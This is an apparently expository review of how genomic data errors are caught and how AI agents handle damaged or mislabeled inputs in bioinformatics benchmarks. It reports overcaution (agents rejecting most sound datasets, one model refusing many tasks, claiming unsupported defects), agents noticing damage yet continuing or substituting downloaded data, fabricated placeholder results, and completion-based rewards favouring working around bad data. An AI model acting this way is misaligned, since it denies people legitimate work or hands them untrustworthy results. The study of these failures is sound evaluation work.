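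Hu and colleagues' laboratories separately genotyped each DNA sample at 96 positions when it arrived, then compared the result with the sequencing data. They found no swaps inside the laboratories. Genotype matching shows whether two files come from the same person but doesn't identify that person, so it could not have exposed a wrong sample sent by a clinic.

RNA reads carry many of the same variants as DNA, so the method also works for matching RNA to DNA. *MBV* (Fort, Panousis and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that matches a file of aligned reads to a file of genotypes and can also detect contamination from another sample. Broman and colleagues had only measurements of gene activity to compare with their mouse genotypes, so they predicted each mouse's genotype from genes whose activity depends strongly on a nearby variant.

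When two files don't match, it often takes a third to show which one is wrong. *Large scale proteomic studies create novel privacy considerations* matched 5,132 sets of protein measurements to genomes and found 18 that didn't fit. In eight cases, a person's protein samples from several visits all matched the genome of the same other person, which suggests that the DNA was mislabeled. In four cases, only one visit's sample didn't match, so the blood sample from that visit was probably the wrong one. The last six people had only one protein sample and one genome each, so there was no way to tell which was wrong.

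*Molecular states during acute COVID-19 reveal distinct etiologies of long-term sequelae* combined sex-specific genes with genotype matching, and used other blood measurements to resolve unclear cases. It relabelled the samples whose owner could be identified and discarded the rest.

Accidental copies need a separate check. *Calling Sample Mix-Ups in Cancer Population Studies* examined a public dataset with four measurements of gene activity for one person. Three matched that person's genotype, but the fourth was identical to a measurement from someone else. Averaging the four might have hidden the error. Comparing every pair of samples finds such copies, because separate measurements never agree to the last decimal place.

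### Relatedness within a family

Family studies offer another test, because a child inherits one base at each position from each parent. A father with AA should not have a child with GG, except through a rare mutation or a sequencing error. If an unrelated man's sample carries the father's label, such conflicts should appear at about 1 in 8 positions where both versions are equally common, or about 125 in 1,000, compared with almost none for the real father.

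Swapping the labels of the mother and father creates no inheritance conflicts, since both are still parents of the child, but the sex test catches it. A swap between two brothers passes both tests, because both are male and fit the same parents. It can be detected only by comparison with an earlier genotype for one of them. If only one brother has the disease, an undetected swap would make the analysis look for the harmful variant in the healthy one.

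Checking against the DNA also can't catch an "affected" status entered in the wrong row. Fa and colleagues test agents on deliberately altered inputs, and a scrambled family table would suit this kind of test because the data are enough to resolve some of the errors but not others.

### Species and genome build

If the label gives the wrong species, fewer reads will match the reference, especially if the two species are distantly related. The protein-coding parts of human and mouse genes agree at roughly 85% of their bases. If the differences fell at random, about one 150-base mouse read in nine would still share a 31-mer with the human gene. A file of 20 million reads would then contain over two million candidate matches. Salmon's alignment score would remove many of them, but enough could remain to pass its ten-fragment minimum and fill a matrix of human genes with counts from mouse reads.

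A mapping rate far below that of the other samples in the batch can reveal a sample from the wrong species. A program such as Kraken 2 can then identify the species if its database includes it. A low rate doesn't prove that the species is wrong, since masked bases also lower the rate, and a human tumour grown in a mouse properly contains reads from both species. Samples from closely related species can go unnoticed. Chimpanzee and human DNA differ at only about 1% of the bases that can be aligned, so a chimpanzee sample would map to the human genome almost as well as a human one.

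An analyst can tell GRCh37 from GRCh38 by chromosome length, but not by mapping rate, because human reads align well to both. Chromosome 1 has 249,250,621 bases in GRCh37 and 248,956,422 in GRCh38, and the header of an alignment file lists the length that the aligner used. A separate list of variants may have no such header, but it usually gives the reference base at each position, which the analyst can compare with the base at that position in the genome. Nearly all the bases match if the build is right, compared with only about a quarter if it is wrong.

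### Errors in reference databases

All of these tests assume the reference is right. In *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases*, Dumitras and Pop describe a mistake in the classification of *Gemmiger formicilis*, a gut bacterium. Around 2012 or 2013, the NCBI database placed its sequence in the wrong major group, the alpha-proteobacteria. Other databases copied the error, and scientists began to remark at meetings on how many alpha-proteobacteria they were finding in human stool. The curators fixed the mistake before it affected published results, but one public site still listed the old classification in April 2026.

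An agent that checked a surprising result against a second database would have found the same answer, because its label was copied from the first. Agreement between databases is useful only if the sequence was classified independently in each. Comparing the sequence with those of well-studied relatives is a better test, and here it would have pointed to other gut bacteria.

Dumitras and Pop also describe human genome sequences that contain DNA from *Mycoplasma*, a bacterium that often contaminates laboratory samples. Many tests for infection begin by removing every read that matches the human reference. If the reference contains *Mycoplasma*, this step can remove the reads the test is meant to find, and the patient gets a false negative. Checking sex genes and matching genotypes would not reveal the error, because the sample and its label are both correct.

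The overall error rate in these databases is unclear. Dumitras and Pop quote an estimate that 18% of genomic records for microbes relevant to biodefence have the wrong species or serotype (a subtype within a species). They suspect that error rates are higher for less-studied organisms, but don't give a figure.

### The Duke chemotherapy trials

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for choosing chemotherapy based on the activity of a patient's genes. For each drug, they took the cancer cell lines that were most sensitive and most resistant to it, picked the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to predict which patients would respond. Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method, so two statisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, tried to reproduce it.

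The data for the drug doxorubicin came without column names, so Baggerly and Coombes identified the cell line in each column by matching the numbers to public measurements. They found that the labels were reversed. The "sensitive" group included a line called NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

In the patient data, only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. After the Duke group issued a correction, the new list still had six samples labelled both sensitive and resistant.

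For the drug cisplatin, the published gene list was off by one row. When each entry is moved back one row, 41 of the 45 match the software's output. The other four included *ERCC1* and *ERCC4*, DNA repair genes that the Duke paper had singled out as biological support for its result. Baggerly and Coombes couldn't get the software to produce any of the four, and the arrays in the study hadn't measured two of them. A plausible gene in the results is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

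For pemetrexed, the gene list had the same one-row error and the sensitive and resistant labels were reversed. With the labels reversed, an otherwise accurate predictor would steer patients towards the drug less likely to help them. Even without these errors, the method's predictions were no better than chance when Baggerly and Coombes repeated it.

By then Duke was using the tests to choose treatments in three clinical trials. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the trials had enrolled 127 patients with breast or lung cancer by July 2010. Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after the National Cancer Institute raised concerns, but restarted them in February 2010. It suspended them again in July 2010 and ended the last one in February 2011.

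The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concluded that Potti had altered data to make the predictions look more accurate, for instance by reversing the responder status of 24 of 133 subjects in one manuscript. Potti neither admitted nor denied this. The finding doesn't list the one-row shift or the pemetrexed reversal among the specific alterations, and both look like the ordinary slips that Baggerly and Coombes had seen in other people's data.

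Duke later surveyed 162 investigators who had worked on 40 papers with Potti. Two-thirds of the papers needed full or partial retraction. The Institute of Medicine reports that none of the investigators had asked questions or called for a retraction before Duke contacted them.

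## Whether agents notice flawed inputs while running a pipeline

An agent can find masked bases, lost scores and many wrong labels with a few ordinary commands, but it may not run them unless asked. The most direct evidence comes from BioAgent Bench, a suite of ten bioinformatics tasks by Fa and colleagues. They deliberately damaged the input files for each task without telling the agent, then read its logs. The agent noticed the damage in seven tasks but carried on anyway in several of them, and they describe only one run as the behaviour they wanted.

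### The tasks and the scoring

Each task consists of a short request, the input files and, where needed, reference data such as a genome. In one task, the agent has to find which genes a yeast switches on or off when it forms a biofilm. In another, it has to identify the viruses in the faeces of a sick dolphin. The request lists the columns of the output table but doesn't mention data quality. Every task has to finish within four hours on 48 GB of memory, which excludes most large human datasets.

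Fa and colleagues ran the models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. Another model, GPT-5.1, acted as the grader. It estimated how many steps each pipeline needed and how many the agent had completed, which gives the completion rate. These are some of the averages over the ten tasks with undamaged data:

| Model | Codex CLI | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
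| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | – | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5% | 90% | 83% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.5% | – | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0% | – | 63% |

The harness can matter as much as the model. Qwen3-Coder completed none of the steps in Codex CLI but almost two-thirds of them in OpenCode, so a model's score in one harness does not reliably predict its score in another.

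A high completion rate is also weak evidence of how an agent handles bad data. The grader received the final table, the expected answer and a list of the files and folders the agent created, but not the agent's commands or messages. An agent creates much the same folders whether the reads it aligns are good or worthless. The grader separately recorded whether the results matched the expected answer, but its instructions prioritized completing the pipeline over getting the results right.

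For the damaged inputs, Fa and colleagues therefore inspected the logs by hand, checking the messages and commands that mentioned a damaged file to see whether the agent had explicitly flagged the problem and whether it had tried to continue. An agent could be counted as detecting a problem even if no warning reached the person reading the results.

The agent in these tests was almost certainly GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI. Fa and colleagues chose that combination to measure how much results vary between runs, and they report the fault tests in the same table. The numbers fit as well. In a separate test, adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the agent's completion of one task, on the evolution of *E. coli*, by 75 percentage points, so it can't have completed more than 25% of that task without the extra text. GPT-5.2's average of 92.5% is exactly what 25% on one task and 100% on the other nine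 would give. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same average, so the arithmetic alone doesn't settle the matter.)

### The ten planted faults

| Task | Planted fault | Noticed? | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in a yeast | Reads with about 90% of bases masked and every score set to 0 | Yes | Ended the run early |
| Evolution of *E. coli* | The same, but only in the ancestor's reads | Yes | Downloaded references and continued |
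| Human variant calling | The same, in the reads | Yes | Continued |
| Bacteria in two environmental samples | The same, in the reads | Yes | Continued |
| Simulated RNA reads | The same, in the reads | Yes | Continued until a program failed |
| Viruses in a dolphin | The same, in the reads | Yes | Not reported |
| Single cells from human muscle | Every entry in the count matrix changed to 777 | Yes | Stopped, as Fa and colleagues wanted |
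| Three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease | Constant values in one model's results table | No | Continued |
| Four *Micrococcus* genomes | 1,600 extra As inserted at random places | No | Continued |
| Cystic fibrosis in a family | Scrambled metadata | No | Continued and gave wrong results |

The agent noticed two of the five kinds of fault. Its overall score of seven out of ten is higher because six of the seven detections involve the same fault.

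The fault it noticed six times is also about as obvious as damage to reads can be. A 36-base read with 90% of its bases masked keeps three or four, and its quality line is 36 exclamation marks. Anyone who prints the first record will see that something is wrong. An agent that doesn't look at the file may still find out at the trimming step, when almost no reads are left. So the six detections are weak evidence that an agent would notice a file with 10% of its bases masked, which can still produce a plausible count matrix.

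### Noticing the damage and carrying on

The agent clearly succeeded only on the single-cell task, where every stored value in the matrix was 777. A gene's count in one cell is usually small, and most counts are zero, so these values can't be real measurements. The agent identified the problem and did no further analysis.

The yeast run also ended early, but it isn't clear how much credit the agent deserves. Fa and colleagues group it with runs that ended either for a good reason or because one failure led to another, and they note that unreadable input can force a stop whatever the agent intends. In the task with simulated RNA reads, the agent recognised the damage but kept going until a later program failed because its input was missing or unusable. If that program had written an empty table and returned an exit code of zero, the agent might have delivered the table.

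In the other cases, the agent usually tried to work around the damage by running a different analysis or downloading data. This is risky, as the *E. coli* task shows. The agent had to compare two evolved lines of bacteria with their common ancestor and report the mutations both lines shared. When it found the ancestor's reads unusable, it downloaded references and continued.

A published *E. coli* genome can replace the ancestor only if the two are identical. Suppose they differ at 50 positions, and each evolved line has acquired five new mutations, two of which occur in both lines. Compared with the published genome, each line shows 55 differences. The task asks for only shared mutations, which should remove noise, but both lines inherited the same 50 differences from the ancestor, so 52 remain and only two are new. The task also asks for mutations with at least a moderate predicted effect,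 which would remove some of both the true and false ones. A damaged blood sample causes the same problem in a tumour analysis, but in the *E. coli* task the agent knew about the damage.

In the human task, an agent given worthless reads could in principle still produce excellent-looking output by downloading the correct answer. The reads come from NA12878, a well-studied genome for which researchers have published a list of correct variants, and the agents had internet access. Fa and colleagues don't describe anything like this, but the possibility is a reason to check where an agent's results came from whenever it reports having worked around a bad file.

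### The faults the agent missed

In the Alzheimer's task, the agent had to find biological pathways (sets of genes that work together) that change in three mouse models of the disease. Researchers usually test whether a pathway contains more genes with changed activity than expected by chance. If every gene in one model has the same p-value, either all of its genes count as changed or none do, so no pathway can stand out. The correct conclusion is that this model can't be compared with the others. But an analysis that runs to the end may report that the models share no pathways, which could be mistaken for a finding about the disease.

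The inserted As are much harder to see. A *Micrococcus* genome has roughly 2.5 million bases, so even if each file received all 1,600 insertions, they would make up less than 0.1% of the sequence. They do disproportionate damage because a cell reads a gene three bases at a time, so one extra base garbles the rest of the protein. A gene of 1,000 bases has about a 47% chance of containing at least one insertion if each file received all 1,600, or about 15% if Fa and colleagues spread them over all four files.

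The insertions also shift every base after them. The task's data include annotation files that list where each gene begins and ends, and towards the end of a long sequence those positions could be wrong by hundreds of bases. An agent could detect this by checking whether the listed genes still begin with a usual start codon, such as ATG. Fa and colleagues write that a human practitioner would typically see that files with implausible values or scrambled meaning can't be trusted. That is surely true of a results table in which nothing varies, but it seems doubtful for the inserted As, which many bioinformaticians would also miss unless they ran a check like the one for start codons.

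The cystic fibrosis task is the only one of the ten with a fault in the labels. Its creators inserted a disease mutation into real sequencing data from a family of four grandparents, two parents and 11 children. Cystic fibrosis is recessive, so an affected child has a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. The search is for a variant that the affected children carry twice and the other relatives carry once or not at all. It only works if the table correctly lists who is affected and how the family members are related.

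This fault should have been easier to catch than most wrong labels, because the request named the three affected children and the scrambled metadata contradicted it. The agent continued and gave wrong results.

The agent may have followed the routine steps for each analysis and noticed only the faults those steps exposed, which would explain all ten outcomes. Reads normally go through trimming or a quality report, and a single-cell analysis normally starts with the total count in each cell, so a routine step would have exposed the damage in all seven tasks where the agent noticed it. A finished results table, an assembled genome and a family table have no equally standard first step. Ten runs can't establish this explanation, and the noticed faults were also more extreme than some of the others, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent has looked at the smaller files.

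### Decoy files and repeated runs

Fa and colleagues also added a misleading extra file to each task. The agent ignored it in eight tasks and used it in two.

In the *Micrococcus* task, the decoy was an *E. coli* genome, which the agent included because it selected every file with the same suffix. The task asks for groups of genes present in all the genomes, so adding a distant relative would remove every group that *E. coli* lacks and leave the list too short without raising an error. In the task on environmental bacteria, the agent searched a decoy database of viruses when it needed one of bacteria. In both tasks, the agent chose a file by its name or because it was there, without checking whether it suited the biology.

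Another test put 800 to 1,900 words of irrelevant background before the request. Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average. In three tasks it fell by 100 points, because the agent kept restating the request and then gave up. This may no longer be a serious problem, since GPT-5.2 is an older model, but it is easy to test by putting a long project description in the working directory.

The results also varied when the inputs had no flaws. For each task except human variant calling, Fa and colleagues compared several runs with the same data and prompt. They measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number that appear in either. They reported a mean of 0.43, which is about the score for two lists of 100 genes with 60 in common. For numerical results, such as p-values and abundances, the mean correlation between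 runs was 0.73.

These averages hide a wide spread, which Fa and colleagues set out in their conference slides:

| Task | Overlap (Jaccard) | Correlation of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated RNA reads | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 1.000 | – |
| Yeast gene activity | 0.978 | 0.995 |
| Dolphin viruses | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Environmental bacteria | 0.395 | 0.746 |
| Alzheimer's mouse models | 0.160 | 0.219 |
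| Single cells | 0.114 | 0.395 |
| *Micrococcus* genomes | 0.004 | – |
| Evolution of *E. coli* | 0.000 | – |

The nine overlaps average 0.48. The published average of 0.43 is their sum divided by ten, which counts the human task, run only once, as a zero. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.

Some of the variation comes from settings. In four runs on the simulated RNA reads, the agent used Salmon each time, but one run kept duplicate transcripts in the index and another switched on corrections for bias. The results still agreed almost perfectly. The Alzheimer's and single-cell tasks leave more choices to the agent, such as which cutoff to use or how to group the cells, and two runs on sound data had little in common. Differences between runs therefore aren't good evidence that the input is damaged. An agent can also make the same mistake every time, so agreement isn't evidence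 that the input is sound.

### How much ten runs can show

Fa and colleagues ran each fault once and ask readers to treat the results as suggestive. If the ten runs were independent trials of the same thing, 7 out of 10 would fit a true detection rate from about 40% to 89% (a 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation for small samples). Even the 6 out of 6 result on masked reads would fit a true rate as low as 61%.

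The real uncertainty is larger because the detection rate depends on the mix of faults, and this mix contained six copies of the easiest one. The agent might have scored 10 out of 10 on ten sets of masked reads, or zero on ten scrambled family tables.

The instructions may also have encouraged the agent to continue. The system prompt for every task included the line "If inputs are missing/ambiguous, try to derive them using other tools." Under the prompt, the agent was to stop once the final result was in the results folder, but there was no instruction for data that can't support a result. An agent that treats unusable ancestor reads as missing and downloads a replacement is more or less following this prompt.

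That instruction could explain much of the agent's tendency to continue, but not every outcome. The single-cell run stopped under the same prompt. An instruction about missing inputs doesn't explain why the agent failed to notice a table of constant values, and a line about ambiguous inputs ought to have helped in the cystic fibrosis task, where the metadata disagreed with the request. Rerunning the ten faults without that line, and again with an explicit instruction to stop when the data are invalid, would show how much the prompt affected the agent's behaviour. Until then, it is safest to read the "continued" rows as what this agent does when its instructions encourage it to finish, as many real instructions do.

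The grader's bias toward completion is a less likely cause. The grader scored runs after they had ended, and people judged the fault tests from the logs, so it had no effect on the count of seven. The bias could affect future models, though, because Fa and colleagues designed the suite partly for training, including reinforcement learning, where a developer rewards a model for scoring well. If the reward is the completion rate, an agent that stops at unusable reads gets a lower reward than one that works around them and fills in the table, so training would reinforce working around bad data instead of stopping.

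### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the ten fault tests on a newer model, or a larger test in which a current agent has to run a full analysis on damaged reads and the prompt doesn't mention data quality. This is a large gap, because OpenAI alone has released several generations of models since GPT-5.2.

The nearest substitute is *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark that uses processed tables. It contains 103 simulated problems in genomics and related fields. Each prompt defines the quantity to estimate but gives no hint about quality control. Li and Ho ran each problem an average of about 29 times per model, so chance affects the results much less than in the BioAgent Bench fault tests.

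In one problem, the agent has to estimate how a genetic variant affects cholesterol. Two of the 60 variants in the data are faulty. One has too many missing genotypes, and the other fails a standard test that compares the number of people with each genotype to the number expected from how common each base is. The cholesterol values are also a problem because some people take statins, and those who came for a blood test aren't typical of everyone invited. Li and Ho describe overlooking a faulty variant as an uncommon failure, and mishandling the statins or the attendance as common ones. Both variant checks are routine in such studies, so this fits the idea that agents catch the errors that a standard workflow checks for.

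Overall, GPT-5.2 solved 9.4% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 25.0%. These rates don't measure how often the agents detected flaws, because a typical problem has six points where a plausible wrong choice spoils the answer. An agent that chose correctly 79% of the time at each point would solve only about a quarter of such problems.

When Li and Ho reviewed the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, they found that in most failed attempts the agent had noticed the relevant clue but not acted on it properly. In one problem, a variant's effect had the wrong sign. GPT-5.4 noticed this and corrected the sign for an intermediate calculation, but reported the original, wrong direction in its answer. GPT-5.5 carried the correction through to its answer. Something similar happened with the masked reads, where noticing the fault was easier than responding to it correctly.

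In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) tested newer models on 129 harder problems and found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. GPT-5.2 solved 4.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7%. The improvement is substantial, but this version is less useful for judging whether agents check data unprompted, because much of the difficulty moves from messy data to statistical reasoning, and the answer format in a sample problem hints at checking by asking for a description of "method and QC".

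Both versions also leave out the most important decision about ruined reads, which is whether to stop. Every problem has a recoverable answer, so stopping is never correct, and an agent could do very well without ever refusing to analyse a file. *DISCERN* (2026) comes closer on labels, because its planted faults include a donor whose recorded sex contradicts the sex genes.

Evidence from outside biology suggests that agents handle flawed inputs much worse when no error message accompanies them. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents faulty responses from their tools. Every agent did worst when the response was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty but carried no error code. The strongest agent, based on DeepSeek, handled 29 of 40 such cases and 76 of the other 80. The weakest, based on Llama, handled 13 of 40 and 64 of 80. When asked for India's current population, three agents gave a figure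 from the 2011 census, although the tool's response included the year. An agent that overlooks the date beside a number will probably also overlook a sample's label.

Agents can also make up results when an analysis goes badly. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of large computational biology tasks, has one failure category for confusing sample identities or otherwise misreading the inputs, and another for writing synthetic or placeholder values instead of results from the real data. *OmicsBench* (2026) found that this kind of fabrication accounted for 20% of Grok 4.3's classified failures, but at most 7% for any other agent it tested.

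Finally, some faults leave nothing for an agent to notice. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, studied the kind of wrong numbers that defective graphics processors produce without reporting an error. In one experiment, an agent used predicted scores to decide which drug candidates to test for a dangerous effect on the heart. The faulty scores changed which compounds it chose but not how many of them were labelled as dangerous, so checking that total would not have revealed the fault.

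The faulty scores had changed 39 decisions. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it reversed none of them, because the old values were still in the agent's history. Yi and colleagues recovered all 39 by returning the agent to its state before it read the file and then supplying verified scores. The same precaution makes sense with sequencing data. Someone who replaces a damaged FASTQ file or corrects a sample sheet halfway through an analysis should delete the files made from the old version and restart the agent in a new session.

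## How agents judge data when asked to inspect it

An agent that overlooks a scrambled family table while running a pipeline might have caught it if asked to check the table. *DISCERN*, a benchmark that Nan Huang and colleagues at the University of California San Diego released in September 2026, tests agents on such requests. The agents flagged nearly every planted fault, but they also flagged most of the sound datasets as faulty.

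### How DISCERN works

The benchmark has 203 tasks at three levels. The first level (79 tasks) covers whether a dataset is fit to analyse, and the second (102 tasks) covers whether the analysis is valid. The third covers forming hypotheses and matters less here. Huang and colleagues built the tasks from real public data in eight fields, including blood RNA from COVID-19 patients, and usually changed one thing per task.

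Of the 79 data-integrity tasks, 64 have a planted fault and eight are clean controls, one per field. The other seven are boundary cases, where something looks like a defect but isn't. In one, a sample from a patient with severe COVID-19 looks different from the rest because of real biology, so the agent should keep it.

Sound and faulty datasets in the same field come with the same prompt and report form, so the agent can't tell from the wording which kind it has. The agent can run Python for up to 20 steps. It has no internet access, so it can't download a replacement for bad data the way the agent in the *E. coli* task did.

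The prompts make it clear that checking is part of the job. One prompt, which Huang and colleagues reproduce from a second-level task, includes the instruction "VERIFY the output is sound before trusting it" and requires a report with fields called "issues_found" and "analysis_usable". A field for issues could encourage an agent to find some, but the benchmark doesn't compare different wordings.

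When the data has a planted fault, an agent earns some credit for noticing a problem, more for naming the right cause, and the most for then taking a suitable action. It gets full credit on a clean control only if it accepts the data. A fixed program assigns the first grade, a language model checks it, and people settle any disagreements.

The ranking covers eight models, from GPT-4.1 (2025) to GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 is unranked because it refused too many tasks, including 29 of the 79 on data integrity. Across the first two levels, it refused four tasks that all eight ranked models solved perfectly, so a refusal isn't evidence that the data is flawed.

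### Faults in bulk and single-cell RNA data

Bulk RNA sequencing measures all the cells in a sample together, while single-cell sequencing measures each one separately. These are some of the faults in the two sets of tasks:

| Data | Planted fault | Sign in the data | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | Genomic DNA in four samples | Many reads from introns (parts of a gene that the cell cuts out of its RNA), and low counts for silent genes | Drop the samples, give them less weight or prepare them again |
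| Bulk | Globin contamination | Haemoglobin genes take a large share of the reads | Remove those genes and adjust the totals |
| Bulk | Wrong sex label | A "male" sample with high *XIST* and no Y-gene activity | Correct the label or find out whose sample it is |
| Bulk | Wrong species in the metadata | The label is mouse, but the gene names are human | Correct the metadata and don't use a mouse reference |
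| Single-cell | Ambient RNA | RNA from other cells appears in each cell's counts | Estimate it from empty droplets and remove it |
| Single-cell | Doublets | One "cell" has high counts and markers of two cell types | Remove it |
| Single-cell | Contradictory metadata | The stated species, laboratory method or cell number doesn't fit | Report the mismatch |

Globin contamination is a common problem with blood, which contains a lot of haemoglobin RNA. Suppose haemoglobin genes account for 60% of the reads in one sample and 10% in another. The other genes then share 40% of the reads in the first sample and 90% in the second. An analyst who adjusts only for total reads would conclude that nearly all the other genes are less than half as active in the first sample as in the second.

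Many single-cell machines trap each cell in a droplet. Burst cells leak RNA into the surrounding liquid, so each droplet also picks up a little of this ambient RNA from other cells. A gene that is active in only one cell type can then seem slightly active in all cell types.

The expected response to the wrong sex label is too generous, because it accepts a simple correction that could hide a sample swap.

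### How often agents found the planted faults

Huang and colleagues recorded 568 attempts at the 71 tasks other than the clean controls:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Right diagnosis and suitable action | 56.2% |
| Noticed a problem but named the wrong cause | 21.7% |
| Right diagnosis but no action | 7.9% |
| Missed the problem entirely | 1.4% |

The rest were mostly partial responses, abstentions and claims that went beyond the evidence. GPT-4.1 gave 35 of the roughly 123 wrong causes. For the seven newer models, the share of complete successes rises to 62% and that of wrong causes falls to 18%.

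Agents' accuracy in naming the cause of a detectable fault varied widely with the type of data. They named the wrong cause in about half of their attempts in single-cell RNA, CRISPR screens (experiments that switch off thousands of genes to see which ones cells need) and data on chemical marks along the genome. In the other five fields, including bulk RNA, they did so in between 4.7% and 12.5% of attempts. One reason may be that many bulk RNA faults leave a specific sign, such as haemoglobin genes at the top of the gene list. Ordinary single-cell data, by contrast, often contains some dying cells, doublets and ambient RNA, so an agent has several plausible causes to choose from.

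In one of the CRISPR faults, the label for the start of the experiment is swapped with one from the end, so the genes that cells need seem to become more common over time. An agent that notices only that the numbers look odd could easily blame a poor experiment.

All eight models perfectly handled seven of the faults, including duplicate records, values on the wrong scale, and DNA sequences that were missing or contained runs of N. The sequence fault is the closest one in DISCERN to the masked reads in BioAgent Bench, and both are obvious to anyone who prints the file.

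### Sound data that agents rejected

Agents earned a perfect score on 60.8% of the 632 data-integrity attempts. On the clean controls, they accepted the data in only 19 of 64 attempts (30%). GPT-6 Astra accepted the data in one of its eight attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in five.

| Model | Credit on faults and boundary cases | Credit on clean controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% | 42% |
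| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77% | 54% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 25% |

The credit for clean controls is higher than the acceptance rate because agents can earn part marks. Astra scored 42%, so it averaged about a third of the marks on the seven datasets it didn't accept. The grading distinguishes excessive caution from calling the data unusable or inventing a defect, so many of the failures may be milder than outright rejection.

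Some may also be disagreements about what counts as a defect. "Clean" means that nobody planted a fault, but real datasets still have imperfections. The clean protein structure, for instance, has no hydrogen atoms. This is normal for a structure determined with X-rays, and the answer key treats adding them as routine preparation. An agent that reports the missing atoms as a defect loses marks, although its next step might be the right one.

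The low miss rate looks less impressive beside these results, because some of the wrong causes agents named could be false alarms that happened to fall on a faulty file. An agent that overlooked the planted fault but complained about something else in the file would count as having noticed a problem and named the wrong cause. Chance alone doesn't explain the low miss rate, though, because random alarms on 70% of datasets would miss 30% of the faults, and the agents missed only 1.4%.

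Eight controls are too few to rank the models by how well they recognise sound data. Accepting one of the eight is consistent with a true acceptance rate of about 2% to 47%, and accepting five is consistent with 31% to 86% (95% Wilson intervals). Huang and colleagues also measured how well the eight fields agreed on the order of the models. For clean controls the agreement score was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives about 0.125. The evidence that agents as a group often fail to accept sound data is stronger, since they failed in 45 of 64 attempts, but those attempts involve only eight datasets.

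### What false alarms cost

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to inspect 1,000 datasets. Assume that 5% are bad and that the agent flags 90% of those. It also flags 70% of the sound datasets, the rate from the clean controls.

1. There are 50 bad datasets, and the agent flags 45 of them.
2. There are 950 sound datasets, and it flags 665 of them.
3. It raises 710 flags in total, and 45 of them are correct. That is 6.3%.

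A flag therefore raises the chance that a dataset is bad from 5% to only 6.3%. Better detection would hardly help, because even if an agent caught all 50 bad datasets, only 7% of its flags would be correct. A missing flag is more informative, since only 5 of the 290 unflagged datasets (1.7%) are bad.

The seven newer models cost an average of between $0.37 and $1.34 per task across DISCERN. The main expense is paying people to follow up the flags. If each flag takes an analyst two hours, the laboratory spends 1,420 hours to find 45 bad datasets, or about 32 hours for each one. Checking all 1,000 datasets without the agent would take 2,000 hours, or 40 for each bad dataset, and would find all 50 if the analyst makes no mistakes.

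The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common bad data is. The last column below uses 46%, the share of public studies in which Toker and colleagues found at least one sex mismatch. Both columns still assume that the agent flags 90% of bad datasets.

| Sound datasets flagged | Correct flags if 5% are bad | Correct flags if 46% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% (Astra's rate) | 5% | 47% |
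| 70% (average of the eight models) | 6% | 52% |
| 37.5% (Opus 5's rate) | 11% | 67% |
| 10% | 32% | 88% |
| 1% | 83% | 99% |

So the same agent could be useful for screening old public studies but a nuisance in a diagnostic laboratory, where bad samples are rare. An agent that flags sound and bad data about equally often, as Astra does, would give the laboratory almost no information.

The real false-alarm rate could be lower than 70%, for example if models flag more problems when they detect that they are being tested. The calculation also ignores how long each flag takes to check. A report that a sample labelled male has high *XIST* and no Y-gene activity takes minutes to confirm, but a vague warning about data quality could take days. Asking the agent to give the evidence for each flag, with the command that produced it, would make many false alarms much quicker to dismiss.

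False alarms can also damage sound data if the agent acts on them. Eight data-integrity tasks required restraint, either because the oddity was real or because the files didn't contain enough evidence to decide. In 24 of the 64 attempts at these tasks, the agent claimed a problem that the evidence didn't support. For example, dropping the unusual patient in the COVID-19 data would remove a severe case from a study of the disease.

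### From noticing a problem to drawing a conclusion

The second level of DISCERN tests what happens after an agent notices a problem. Of its 102 tasks, 78 contain a trap, such as an unsuitable default setting or a technical difference between batches that looks like biology. Agents earned full credit for recognising the problem in 425 of 624 attempts. In 126 of those 425 (29.6%), they earned only half credit for reflecting it in their results and conclusions. This share ranged from 19.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

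Some of these scores depend on how the agent handled the data, not on how it worded its conclusion, so half credit doesn't always mean that it overstated its findings. Still, Li and Ho also found a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it.

In one task, the agent has to map H3K27me3, a chemical mark that often covers long stretches of DNA where genes are switched off. A standard program looks for narrow peaks by default. With that setting, it runs without an error but breaks the long stretches into fragments and reports a total of 3.4 million bases instead of about 6.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both identified this problem and switched to the broad setting. Sol reported 6.43 million bases. Opus reported 28.21 million, more than four times the correct total, and received no credit for correctness. A reader who saw only Opus's warning about the default setting might have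 trusted its total more.

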